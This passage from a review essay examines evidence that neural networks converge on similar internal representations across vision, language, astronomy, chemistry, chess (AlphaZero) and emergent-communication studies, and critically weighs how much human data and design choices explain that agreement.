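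Researchers recorded which colours tend to occur near one another in photographs and placed those colours close together. The layout resembled human colour space, and so did layouts from language models trained only on text. This suggests that the human layout partly reflects how colours are distributed in ordinary scenes. But the photographs stored colour in a format designed for human eyes, so the result is weak evidence about a learner with other receptors.

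Huh and colleagues also warn that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make systems converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Available hardware favours some designs over others, with a similar effect. They don't expect systems built for one narrow purpose to converge.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of pictures and captions with 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, CKA rose with the language model's ability (correlation 0.86). After calibration, the correlation fell to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. The two measures differed in a similar way when video was compared with text.

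Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable networks increasingly place the same items near each other, but do not converge on the distances between items. Even a version of CKA that emphasised short distances showed no alignment after calibration. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, because it concerns relations between things.

Two networks that agree about neighbours might both place a robin near a sparrow. It is less clear that they would agree on where birds end and other animals begin, since the boundary of a large category also depends on items that aren't close neighbours. The calibration removes only agreement due to chance, which it estimates by shuffling the items. Shuffling also destroys agreement due to human photographers or a shared file format, so the chance estimate doesn't include that agreement and the calibration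 doesn't remove it.

### What 162 vision models share

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, asked which visual properties networks share and why. They showed 162 networks 12 pictures of each of 1,854 kinds of object, or 22,248 pictures in all. The networks included 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers.

Each network's similarity matrix was summarised with 50 dimensions, each of which gives every picture a weight of zero or more. One dimension might give high weights to animals and another to red things. Two pictures are similar when they have high weights on the same dimensions.

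The researchers then gave each dimension a universality score for how consistently it reappeared in other networks. For every two networks, they paired the dimensions one to one and scored each pair by the squared cosine of the angle between their weights. Suppose a dimension gives a dog, a cat and a cup the weights 2, 1 and 0, and its partner gives them 1, 2 and 0. The cosine is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (√5 × √5), or 0.8, so the pair scores 0.64. If the partner responded only to the cup, the pair would score 0. The researchers averaged each dimension's scores over all the other networks and used shuffled pictures to correct for chance.

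The 8,100 dimensions scored between almost 0 and 0.54. Separate runs of the analysis on the same network typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions fell well short of the practical maximum.

People recruited online looked at the 64 pictures with the highest weights on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They saw no clear pattern in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions and 4 per cent of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80 per cent grouped pictures by meaning or by both meaning and appearance. But universal dimensions contributed no more than the others to a network's own similarity matrix. Much of the way each network organises pictures is therefore specific to that network.

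Mahner and colleagues then compared the average universality of networks that differed mainly in one factor:

| Factor | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 of four types, trained to classify the same pictures | no significant difference |
| Objective | 23 of one design, trained on the same pictures for different visual tasks | highest for recognising objects and scenes, lowest for two-dimensional tasks such as removing noise |
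| Objective | 10 of one design, trained without labels by different methods | a large difference, but not significant after correction |
| Training data | 12, trained on a smaller or larger version of ImageNet | no significant difference |
| Training data | 7 of one design, trained on different collections of web pictures and captions | unusually similar scores |
| Training data | 4, trained on different kinds of picture | 0.056 for faces alone, 0.102 to 0.106 for varied objects |

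They conclude that no single factor accounts for universality. The table supports this for the changes that AI developers usually make, such as replacing one large set of web images with another. Larger changes had larger effects. Training on faces alone roughly halved the score, and the choice of visual task accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation among the 23 networks. Some of the other groups were too small to rule out a substantial effect.

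Two architectures can have the same average universality without sharing the same dimensions. If half the networks used one set of dimensions and the other half used a completely different set, every network would have the same average. Such a clean split is unlikely, however, because the ranking of universality scores stayed largely the same when whole families of models were left out.

A 2024 study by Conwell and colleagues seems to suggest otherwise. Mahner and colleagues cite it among the evidence that training data and objectives often matter more than architecture for how well networks match brains and behaviour. The two studies used mostly the same networks but addressed different questions. A change in training data could bring a network closer to the human brain without making its dimensions more common among other networks.

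Networks with more universal dimensions also matched people better. In one test, people saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. A network's average universality correlated at 0.76 with how well it predicted their choices. When the researchers split each network's dimensions in half by universality, the more universal half predicted 42 per cent of the choices and the less universal half 37 per cent, compared with 33 per cent by guessing. Universality also correlated at 0.74 with how well networks predicted activity in a visual area of the macaque brain.

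Mahner and colleagues suggest that networks and brains agree because the same visual world shaped both. This is plausible, but as they acknowledge, the networks were trained on pictures people took, and mostly for purposes people find useful. When other researchers trained nine models further to match human judgements, eight became more universal. This could be because human judgements capture the structure of the visual world, or because the other networks had already absorbed human habits of grouping. The macaque result makes purely human culture a less likely explanation, but it doesn't exclude shared biology, since macaques are primates with eyes much like ours.

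### Untrained networks and the effect of architecture

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that training made 14 language models less alike. We would expect the opposite if networks converge because they learn about the same world. They gave the models 800 reasoning problems and compared their internal activity with that of untrained networks of the same designs. Average similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.864 between untrained networks and 0.612 between trained ones. Similarity was also higher between untrained networks by a nearest-neighbour measure, at 0.592 against 0.435.

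Usama and Chang conclude that a shared architecture makes the networks similar from the start and that training makes them less similar. An untrained network still passes on information about its input, but mixes it at random. Two problems with similar wording could therefore have similar representations in every untrained network, even though none of the networks has learned what the words mean.

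The CKA figures call for caution because Usama and Chang didn't calibrate them as Gröger and colleagues recommend, and chance scores are high when models have more features than there are problems, as these did. They also report values between 0.83 and 0.90 for trained models on subsets of the same problems, but don't explain why the overall figure is only 0.612. The nearest-neighbour result is harder to dismiss because unrelated lists of five neighbours would share less than 1 per cent of their entries.

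In a smaller study, whether training made two models more similar depended on the measure. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared the language models Qwen2 and FLAN-T5. In their middle layers, CKA fell from about 0.81 before training to about 0.01 after, while nearest-neighbour similarity rose from 0.05–0.06 to 0.18–0.30. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low CKA to a few extremely large activation values in the trained models, which have less influence on neighbour rankings. The study compared only this pair of models before and after training, so it doesn't overturn Usama and Chang's result.

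The same study suggests that architecture has an effect. FLAN-T5 represents each word using the words on both sides of it, whereas the other three models use only the words before it. Those three were more similar to one another (CKA of 0.16 to 0.42) than to FLAN-T5 (0.11 at most), but the two ranges overlapped when similarity was measured by nearest neighbours. The study covered only four small models and 24 pairs of concepts, so it is weak evidence about language models in general.

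Networks can also agree without having learned something true. In Usama and Chang's study, CKA was higher for problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than for those that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do a calculation. In the other subjects, models may have represented a question similarly because none of them had worked out how to answer it.

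Architecture seemed to matter more in a study of world models, networks that predict how their surroundings will change after an action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained prediction networks of the same design to control objects in five simulated environments. Each network received its visual input from a different vision model, which stayed fixed during training.

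The prediction networks started with fairly different internal representations. Over ten rounds of training, those with transformer-based vision models generally became more similar in which items they represented as close together, although longer training didn't always increase the similarity further. The representations in the network with a convolutional vision model, ResNet, remained different from the others.

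The researchers also joined the first three layers of one prediction network to the last three of another and trained small adapters to connect them. One such combination completed 90 per cent of trials in a simple maze and 62 per cent in a harder environment with a wall. Another completed 72 per cent in the maze but none in the harder environment. Agreement about neighbours therefore doesn't always mean that one network can use another's representations.

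Factors other than architecture may also have contributed to ResNet's isolation. The vision models had learned from different data with different objectives, and the network that used ResNet was much worse at several tasks. It succeeded in 26 per cent of object-pushing trials, compared with 68 to 90 per cent for the others. A fairer comparison would use a convolutional model and a transformer of similar quality, trained on the same pictures.

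### Monkeys, people and abstract tasks

Networks can also resemble people on simple tasks but differ from them on abstract ones. *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (Li, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 200 trained networks alongside macaques, American children and adults, and Tsimane' people from Bolivia. The Tsimane' farm and forage, and many have had little formal education.

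All the groups did match-to-sample tasks, in which a participant sees one item and chooses which of several others goes with it. The three tasks involved the similarity of pictures in appearance and meaning, the regularity of shapes, and the relations between things. In a relational task, the sample might be two identical circles, and the choices might be two identical squares or a triangle and a star. The squares are the correct match because they are also identical to each other, although neither looks like a circle. According to *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024), fewer species can solve relational matching than simple matching, and human children master it later.

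As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' choices differed more from those of American adults, and so did the monkeys'. Yet the networks' internal representations shared some structure with those of every human group, including the Tsimane', so schooling probably isn't the only source of that structure. How closely a network matched people depended on its architecture, size and training, and on whether it had learned from language. If learning from language makes a network's choices more like people's, some of the agreement on abstract tasks could be inherited from people through language.

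Despite the divergence, monkeys may have some abstract shape concepts. Live Science's *Monkeys have a basic intuition for geometry, study suggests* describes a similar experiment with macaques, 58 American preschoolers and 79 Tsimane' adults. If people and monkeys share an intuition for geometry, human culture can't be its only source, but both could have inherited it from a common ancestor.

### Different boundaries behind the same answers

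Suppose one learner distinguishes apples from bananas by colour and another by shape. Out of 1,000 ordinary pictures, 980 show a red, round apple or a long, yellow banana, and the other 20 show round, yellow apples. The learners agree on 98 per cent of the pictures. They would agree on only half of a test set with equal numbers of red round, red long, yellow round and yellow long fruit. Test items therefore have to separate features that normally occur together, just as a crossed experiment separates factors in the learners.

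Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a related point about similarity scores. The philosopher Jerry Fodor noted that a mental state usually caused by dogs might also occur when someone sees a horse in poor light. We can't tell from its causes alone whether the state means "dog" or "dog, or horse in poor light". Landau and Keren argue that researchers must also find out how the rest of the system uses a representation. Two networks could arrange ordinary pictures in the same way and still treat the badly lit horse differently.

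In experiments from 2018 onwards, researchers made images that combined the outline of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. People usually saw a cat, but many convolutional networks classified the image as an elephant. Ordinary photographs had not revealed this difference because a cat's shape and texture nearly always appear together. Later networks trained on larger and more varied data relied more on shape, but Mahner and colleagues still list a greater reliance on texture among the known differences between vision models and people.

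Networks also differ from people in how they respond to adversarial images. These are pictures with small changes, often too slight for people to notice, that an experimenter has calculated to make a network give the wrong answer. A network that correctly classifies thousands of panda photographs might call a slightly altered one a gibbon. Training networks on altered pictures makes them more resistant to such changes, but often somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures.

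A model metamer is an artificial picture or sound that produces nearly the same internal activity in a network as a natural one. The name comes from the term for different lights that look identical to people. Metamers from the later layers of many networks look or sound like noise to people, and other networks often fail to recognise them too. A network with such metamers is therefore insensitive to some differences that people and other networks can detect. Training networks to resist adversarial images makes their metamers easier for people to recognise. Most of this work used classifiers that are now several years old, so its error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The method still works on any network whose internal activity researchers can measure.

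*Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (2022) extended the idea from single pictures to whole tasks. Some tasks followed simple abstract rules, while others had very similar statistics but didn't come from those rules. People did better on the rule-based tasks, whereas networks did slightly better on the others. This suggests that people used the rules, while networks used statistical patterns that usually accompany them. A network could therefore do well on a rule-based task without the concept a person would use to solve it.

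## What happens when sensors differ or human data are removed?

Nearly all the networks compared so far learned from photographs that people took or text that people wrote, and changing a network's design or objective doesn't remove this human influence. Learners with non-human senses or no human examples are the most informative tests, because they are less likely to have inherited their categories from people.

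Few artificial learners are free of human influence. Most large collections of data exist because people found the contents worth recording, and developers often start from a network already trained on photographs because training a new one is expensive. When they build a network for an unusual sensor, they may also train it to reproduce the representations of a photograph network. The two networks will then have similar representations whether or not the new sensor's data would have led to the same categories, so only separately trained networks can test whether different data produce the same categories.

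### Radar

Synthetic aperture radar, which satellites and aircraft use to map the ground, sends out microwaves and records their echoes. A calm lake and a smooth runway both appear dark in the resulting images because they reflect the waves away from the antenna. A red roof and a blue one look the same if they have the same shape and material. A learner with only radar data would have no basis for grouping things by colour, but it might still separate buildings from woods.

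*FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (2026) reports that networks trained only on optical images usually have limited ability on radar images without further training. Some may mistake a radar shadow, which is ground hidden from the antenna, for a shadow cast by the sun. These limitations are not evidence against convergence, because the networks were not trained on radar images.

Some networks that learn from radar can't be used to test convergence either. *SAREO-FM* (2026) describes one called SARMAE, which learns to match the features that DINOv3, a vision network, extracts from an optical image of the same place. *Annotation-Free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation for Remote-Sensing Images* (2025) uses the same approach with CLIP as the teacher. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, so the radar network can acquire groupings that come partly from human words, even though it was never trained on descriptions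 of radar images.

A better test would train one network on radar alone and another on photographs alone, then compare how they arrange the same new scenes.

### Galaxies through different instruments

Research on galaxies comes closer to this test. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) compared eleven families of networks on optical images from the ground, infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope, and spectra, which record a galaxy's brightness at each wavelength instead of its shape. They also measured how well a simple formula could recover physical properties from each network's representations. These properties included the mass of a galaxy's stars and its redshift, the stretching of its light that indicates its distance.

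Networks that encoded the galaxies' physical properties better also agreed more across instruments on which galaxies were alike, even between images and spectra.

The comparisons between optical and infrared images are weaker evidence for convergence than they might seem, because the same network processed both. Most of the networks had been trained on ordinary photographs, and the researchers put three infrared bands into the red, green and blue input channels. A separate network, Specformer, processed the spectra. Borrell and colleagues say it was never exposed to images, but they also list its training as contrastive, which usually means training a network to match pairs of inputs. If those pairs were spectra and images of the same galaxies, this training produced some of the agreement.

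One of the image networks, AstroPT, was trained only on telescope images. Its similarity to the other networks followed the same trends as theirs, so the agreement doesn't depend on every network having been trained on ordinary photographs. But AstroPT is a single design in three sizes. The researchers also tested it on images already cropped around individual galaxies, so it did not have to pick out a galaxy as a separate object.

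Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, asked whether networks whose representations have similar neighbours also encode physical properties in the same way. They tested 36 networks, and agreement about neighbours was above chance in all 139 comparisons. They then fitted a formula that predicts redshift from a network's representations of one survey's images, and applied it unchanged to the same network's representations of another survey's images. They scored the predictions with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. For an optical survey and a Webb survey, *R*² averaged 0.50 when the formula was fitted and tested on the same survey. Every transfer to the other survey scored below zero, with a median of −1.43.

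Two maps can show the same buildings next to each other although one has north at the top and the other has east. The rule "higher on the page means further north" works on the first map but fails on the second until someone turns it. Duraphe and colleagues deliberately allowed no such adjustment. Their result is good evidence that the representations don't share one code for redshift, but it doesn't rule out a translation between two codes.

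The two studies also differ on whether larger networks agree more. Borrell and colleagues found that agreement about neighbours rose with size in 60 of 96 comparisons. Duraphe and colleagues found no such tendency after allowing for differences in design and in the width of the representations.

### Molecules as strings and as coordinates

Chemists can write ethanol as the string "CCO" or as a list of nine atoms with three coordinates each. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins that use such formats. They used the models as published, without training them to match one another.

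Models given small molecules as strings partly agreed with models given them as coordinates about which molecules were alike. They agreed less than models given the same format, but more than picture and text models did in the best earlier results. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) also reports that separately trained vision and language models agree much less than models with the same kind of input.

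Agreement between models of protein sequences and models of protein structures was nearly twice the best result for small molecules. However, two of the models, ESM3 and ProstT5, are in both groups, so some of this agreement may come from comparing a model with itself.

According to Edamadaka and colleagues, models given strings and models given atomic coordinates agreed about small molecules because the two formats contained much the same information. A string specifies which atoms are bonded, and the molecules in the test were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the bonds largely determined the coordinates. By contrast, the human eye discards differences that a spectrometer records.

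Among models of materials, those that predicted energy more accurately also agreed more closely with the best model. Models with different designs trained on the same dataset were more alike than models with the same design trained on different datasets.

The pattern changed when the researchers tested the models on large molecules unlike the materials most of them had learned from. Nearly all the models did badly, but they represented the molecules in very similar ways that left out important information. Their agreement was a sign of shared failure, as it may have been for the reasoning problems that most language models got wrong.

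These models can't show whether a learner would discover atoms, because chemists had already divided the molecules into atoms. Many also learned to predict energies computed in simulations that physicists had designed. The study is good evidence that different notations can lead to similar representations, but much weaker evidence about learners that start from raw measurements.

### Chess without human games

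AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It started with the rules and a network with random weights, and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in its network.

For each concept, such as king safety, a program gave every position a value. The researchers then tried to predict that value from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, and checked the predictions on new positions. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8, an older chess program with an explicit formula for judging positions. The researchers programmed another 116 themselves.

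AlphaZero's internal activity predicted Stockfish's overall score well, with an *r*² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. It also indicated whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. Many concepts were easier to predict from this activity than from the raw board, so the network must have partly computed them. A second AlphaZero, trained from scratch, gave similar results.

Other concepts were hard or impossible to recover, and a disproportionate number of these concerned pawns. The method may be partly responsible, because it penalised formulas that drew on many parts of the network, and there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

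Some of the errors also had a pattern. In 12 positions, the researchers' formula predicted a score far more favourable to White than Stockfish's own, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring formula can leave this out because another part of the program works through exchanges of pieces, whereas the output of AlphaZero's network has to reflect more of what happens next.

The experiment is strong evidence that a learner can form human-like concepts without human examples. But McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a successful prediction doesn't prove that the network uses the concept, since it may encode something else that usually occurs with it. The researchers also chose which concepts to look for and tested them on positions from human games. "King safety" matters to any good player because losing the king loses the game, so the concept reflects the rules of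 a game that people invented.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked instead for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They took positions in which a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero preferred different moves. In each position, they looked for a pattern of activity that distinguished AlphaZero's chosen sequence of moves from worse ones it had considered.

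They then tested whether examples of each concept could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet know it, and discarded the 97.6 per cent of candidates that failed. They also discarded 27.1 per cent of the remainder, because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not consistently describe them better than patterns from human games. That left 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

Four of the world's best grandmasters tried puzzles based on 13 of the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) before studying and in 24 of 51 (47 per cent) afterwards. Their results improved for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a small pawn move that later made it worthwhile to give up the queen for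 a bishop and a knight.

The study had only four players and no comparison group that studied other puzzles. Schut and colleagues accept that the grandmasters may have learned partly to look for strange moves in general. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), suggests that AlphaZero and people differ in which concepts they treat as relevant to a position. For example, people tend to give priority to moving the king to safety, whereas AlphaZero sometimes played to gain space instead.

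This fits the *useful* version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which different learners use different parts of a shared set of concepts. However, the first filter kept only concepts that another learner could learn from examples, so the experiment can't measure how many of AlphaZero's concepts people couldn't learn.

### Recovering physical variables

Planets and pendulums, unlike chess pieces, don't move according to rules that people invented. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) describes SciNet, a network built to find the variables behind such motion. One part of SciNet compresses observations into a few numbers, and the other answers questions using only those numbers. Given the early positions of a pendulum that gradually slows down, SciNet stored its frequency and its rate of slowing as two separate numbers.

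In another test, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict their directions in later weeks. The data came from a simulation of the sky during Copernicus's lifetime. Mars sometimes appears to stop and move backwards when seen from Earth, but in the simulation Earth and Mars move steadily around the Sun, by about 6.9 and 3.7 degrees a week. SciNet stored combinations of the two sun-centred angles, although it had received only the view from Earth.

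The researchers had made this result much more likely by allowing SciNet to update its stored numbers each week only by adding a constant. Both sun-centred angles change by a constant amount each week, and so do combinations of them, such as their sum, which grows by about 10.6 degrees a week, and their difference, which grows by about 3.2. The direction of Mars from Earth doesn't change by a constant amount, so SciNet couldn't have used it as one of its variables.

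Iten and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the restriction. The choice may be reasonable, since variables that change simply would make prediction easier for many kinds of learner. But the simulation also gave the planets circular orbits. Mars's real orbit is an ellipse, and the planet moves faster when it is nearer the Sun, so its sun-centred angle doesn't grow by the same amount each week.

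*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) reports a similar result with another method, again using uniform circular orbits. *Exploring fundamental laws of classical mechanics via predicting the orbits of planets* (2021) used a more general type of network and found that information about the Sun was crucial for the network's predictions to generalise. In each case, researchers had already identified the Sun and planets as the relevant objects.

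In 2022, Boyuan Chen and colleagues removed that help by starting from videos of moving systems. They obtained the right number of variables, but not always familiar ones. A double pendulum, in which one rod hangs from another, has four variables: the angle and speed of each rod. A network could store the sum and difference of the angles instead of the angles themselves, or a more complicated mixture, without losing information. Describing the pendulum takes four variables, but different learners can use different equivalent sets. We should therefore expect a machine's physical concepts to be translatable into ours more often than they are identical to ours.

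### Signals that agents invent

Artificial learners can communicate without forming familiar categories, although short messages, which have to leave out most of the detail, might encourage such categories. In Bouchacourt and Baroni's *How agents see things* (2018), pairs of networks played a guessing game in which both saw the same two pictures, one sent a symbol to indicate the target, and the other had to choose it. The partners' representations came to match each other almost perfectly but did not capture the conceptual properties of the objects in the pictures.

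This can happen because the game doesn't require object concepts. If one picture shows a dog and the other a car, a symbol that means "the brighter picture" is enough to identify the target. The partners also trained together and succeeded only if they understood each other, so their agreement is not convergence between separate learners. To test for convergence, researchers would have to compare pairs that had never played together.

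*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) uses a harder game, in which the receiver must pick the target from 128 pictures. Even this doesn't guarantee object concepts, because seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether the top left corner is bright, can distinguish up to 2^7, or 128, pictures. The study therefore also changes the agents' visual systems and the game to find out what encourages meaningful signals.

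When human-like signals do appear, they may come from the agents' visual system. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that researchers usually give agents a fixed, pretrained vision network. If that network learned from photographs with human labels, it might already separate dogs from cars before the agents exchange any signals. The study instead deliberately varies the agents' visual processing to relate differences in what they see to differences in how they communicate.

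### What people still supplied

Each of these experiments removes some human influence but keeps some:

| Learners | Familiar structure that appeared | What people had supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Networks for galaxies | similarities between galaxies | pictures of single galaxies and, for most networks, ordinary photographs |
| Models of matter | similarities between molecules | atoms, and often energies to predict |
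| AlphaZero | threats and overall advantage | the rules of chess and the list of concepts to test |
| SciNet | sun-centred angles | the relevant objects, circular orbits and a rule for change |
| Signalling agents | little sign of object concepts | the pictures and the guessing game |

The familiar concepts tended to appear where they helped with the task. To win, AlphaZero had to deal with threats, but the signalling agents could succeed without knowing what a dog was. This supports the prediction that learners with the same problem will often find related solutions, even without human examples. It is weaker evidence that they will share our everyday categories, because none of these learners had to sit down, find food or avoid poison.

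Researchers can't remove every human choice, since someone has to decide where to put a sensor and what the learner should predict, but they can vary these choices. They could put a radar and a heat-sensing camera on the same street, record at fixed times, and train a separate network to predict each sensor's next reading. If both networks distinguished people from vehicles, a shared sensor type could not explain the match. Repeating the experiment in a forest, with other prediction tasks, would test whether networks trained there also distinguished deer from trees, and whether that depended on the task.
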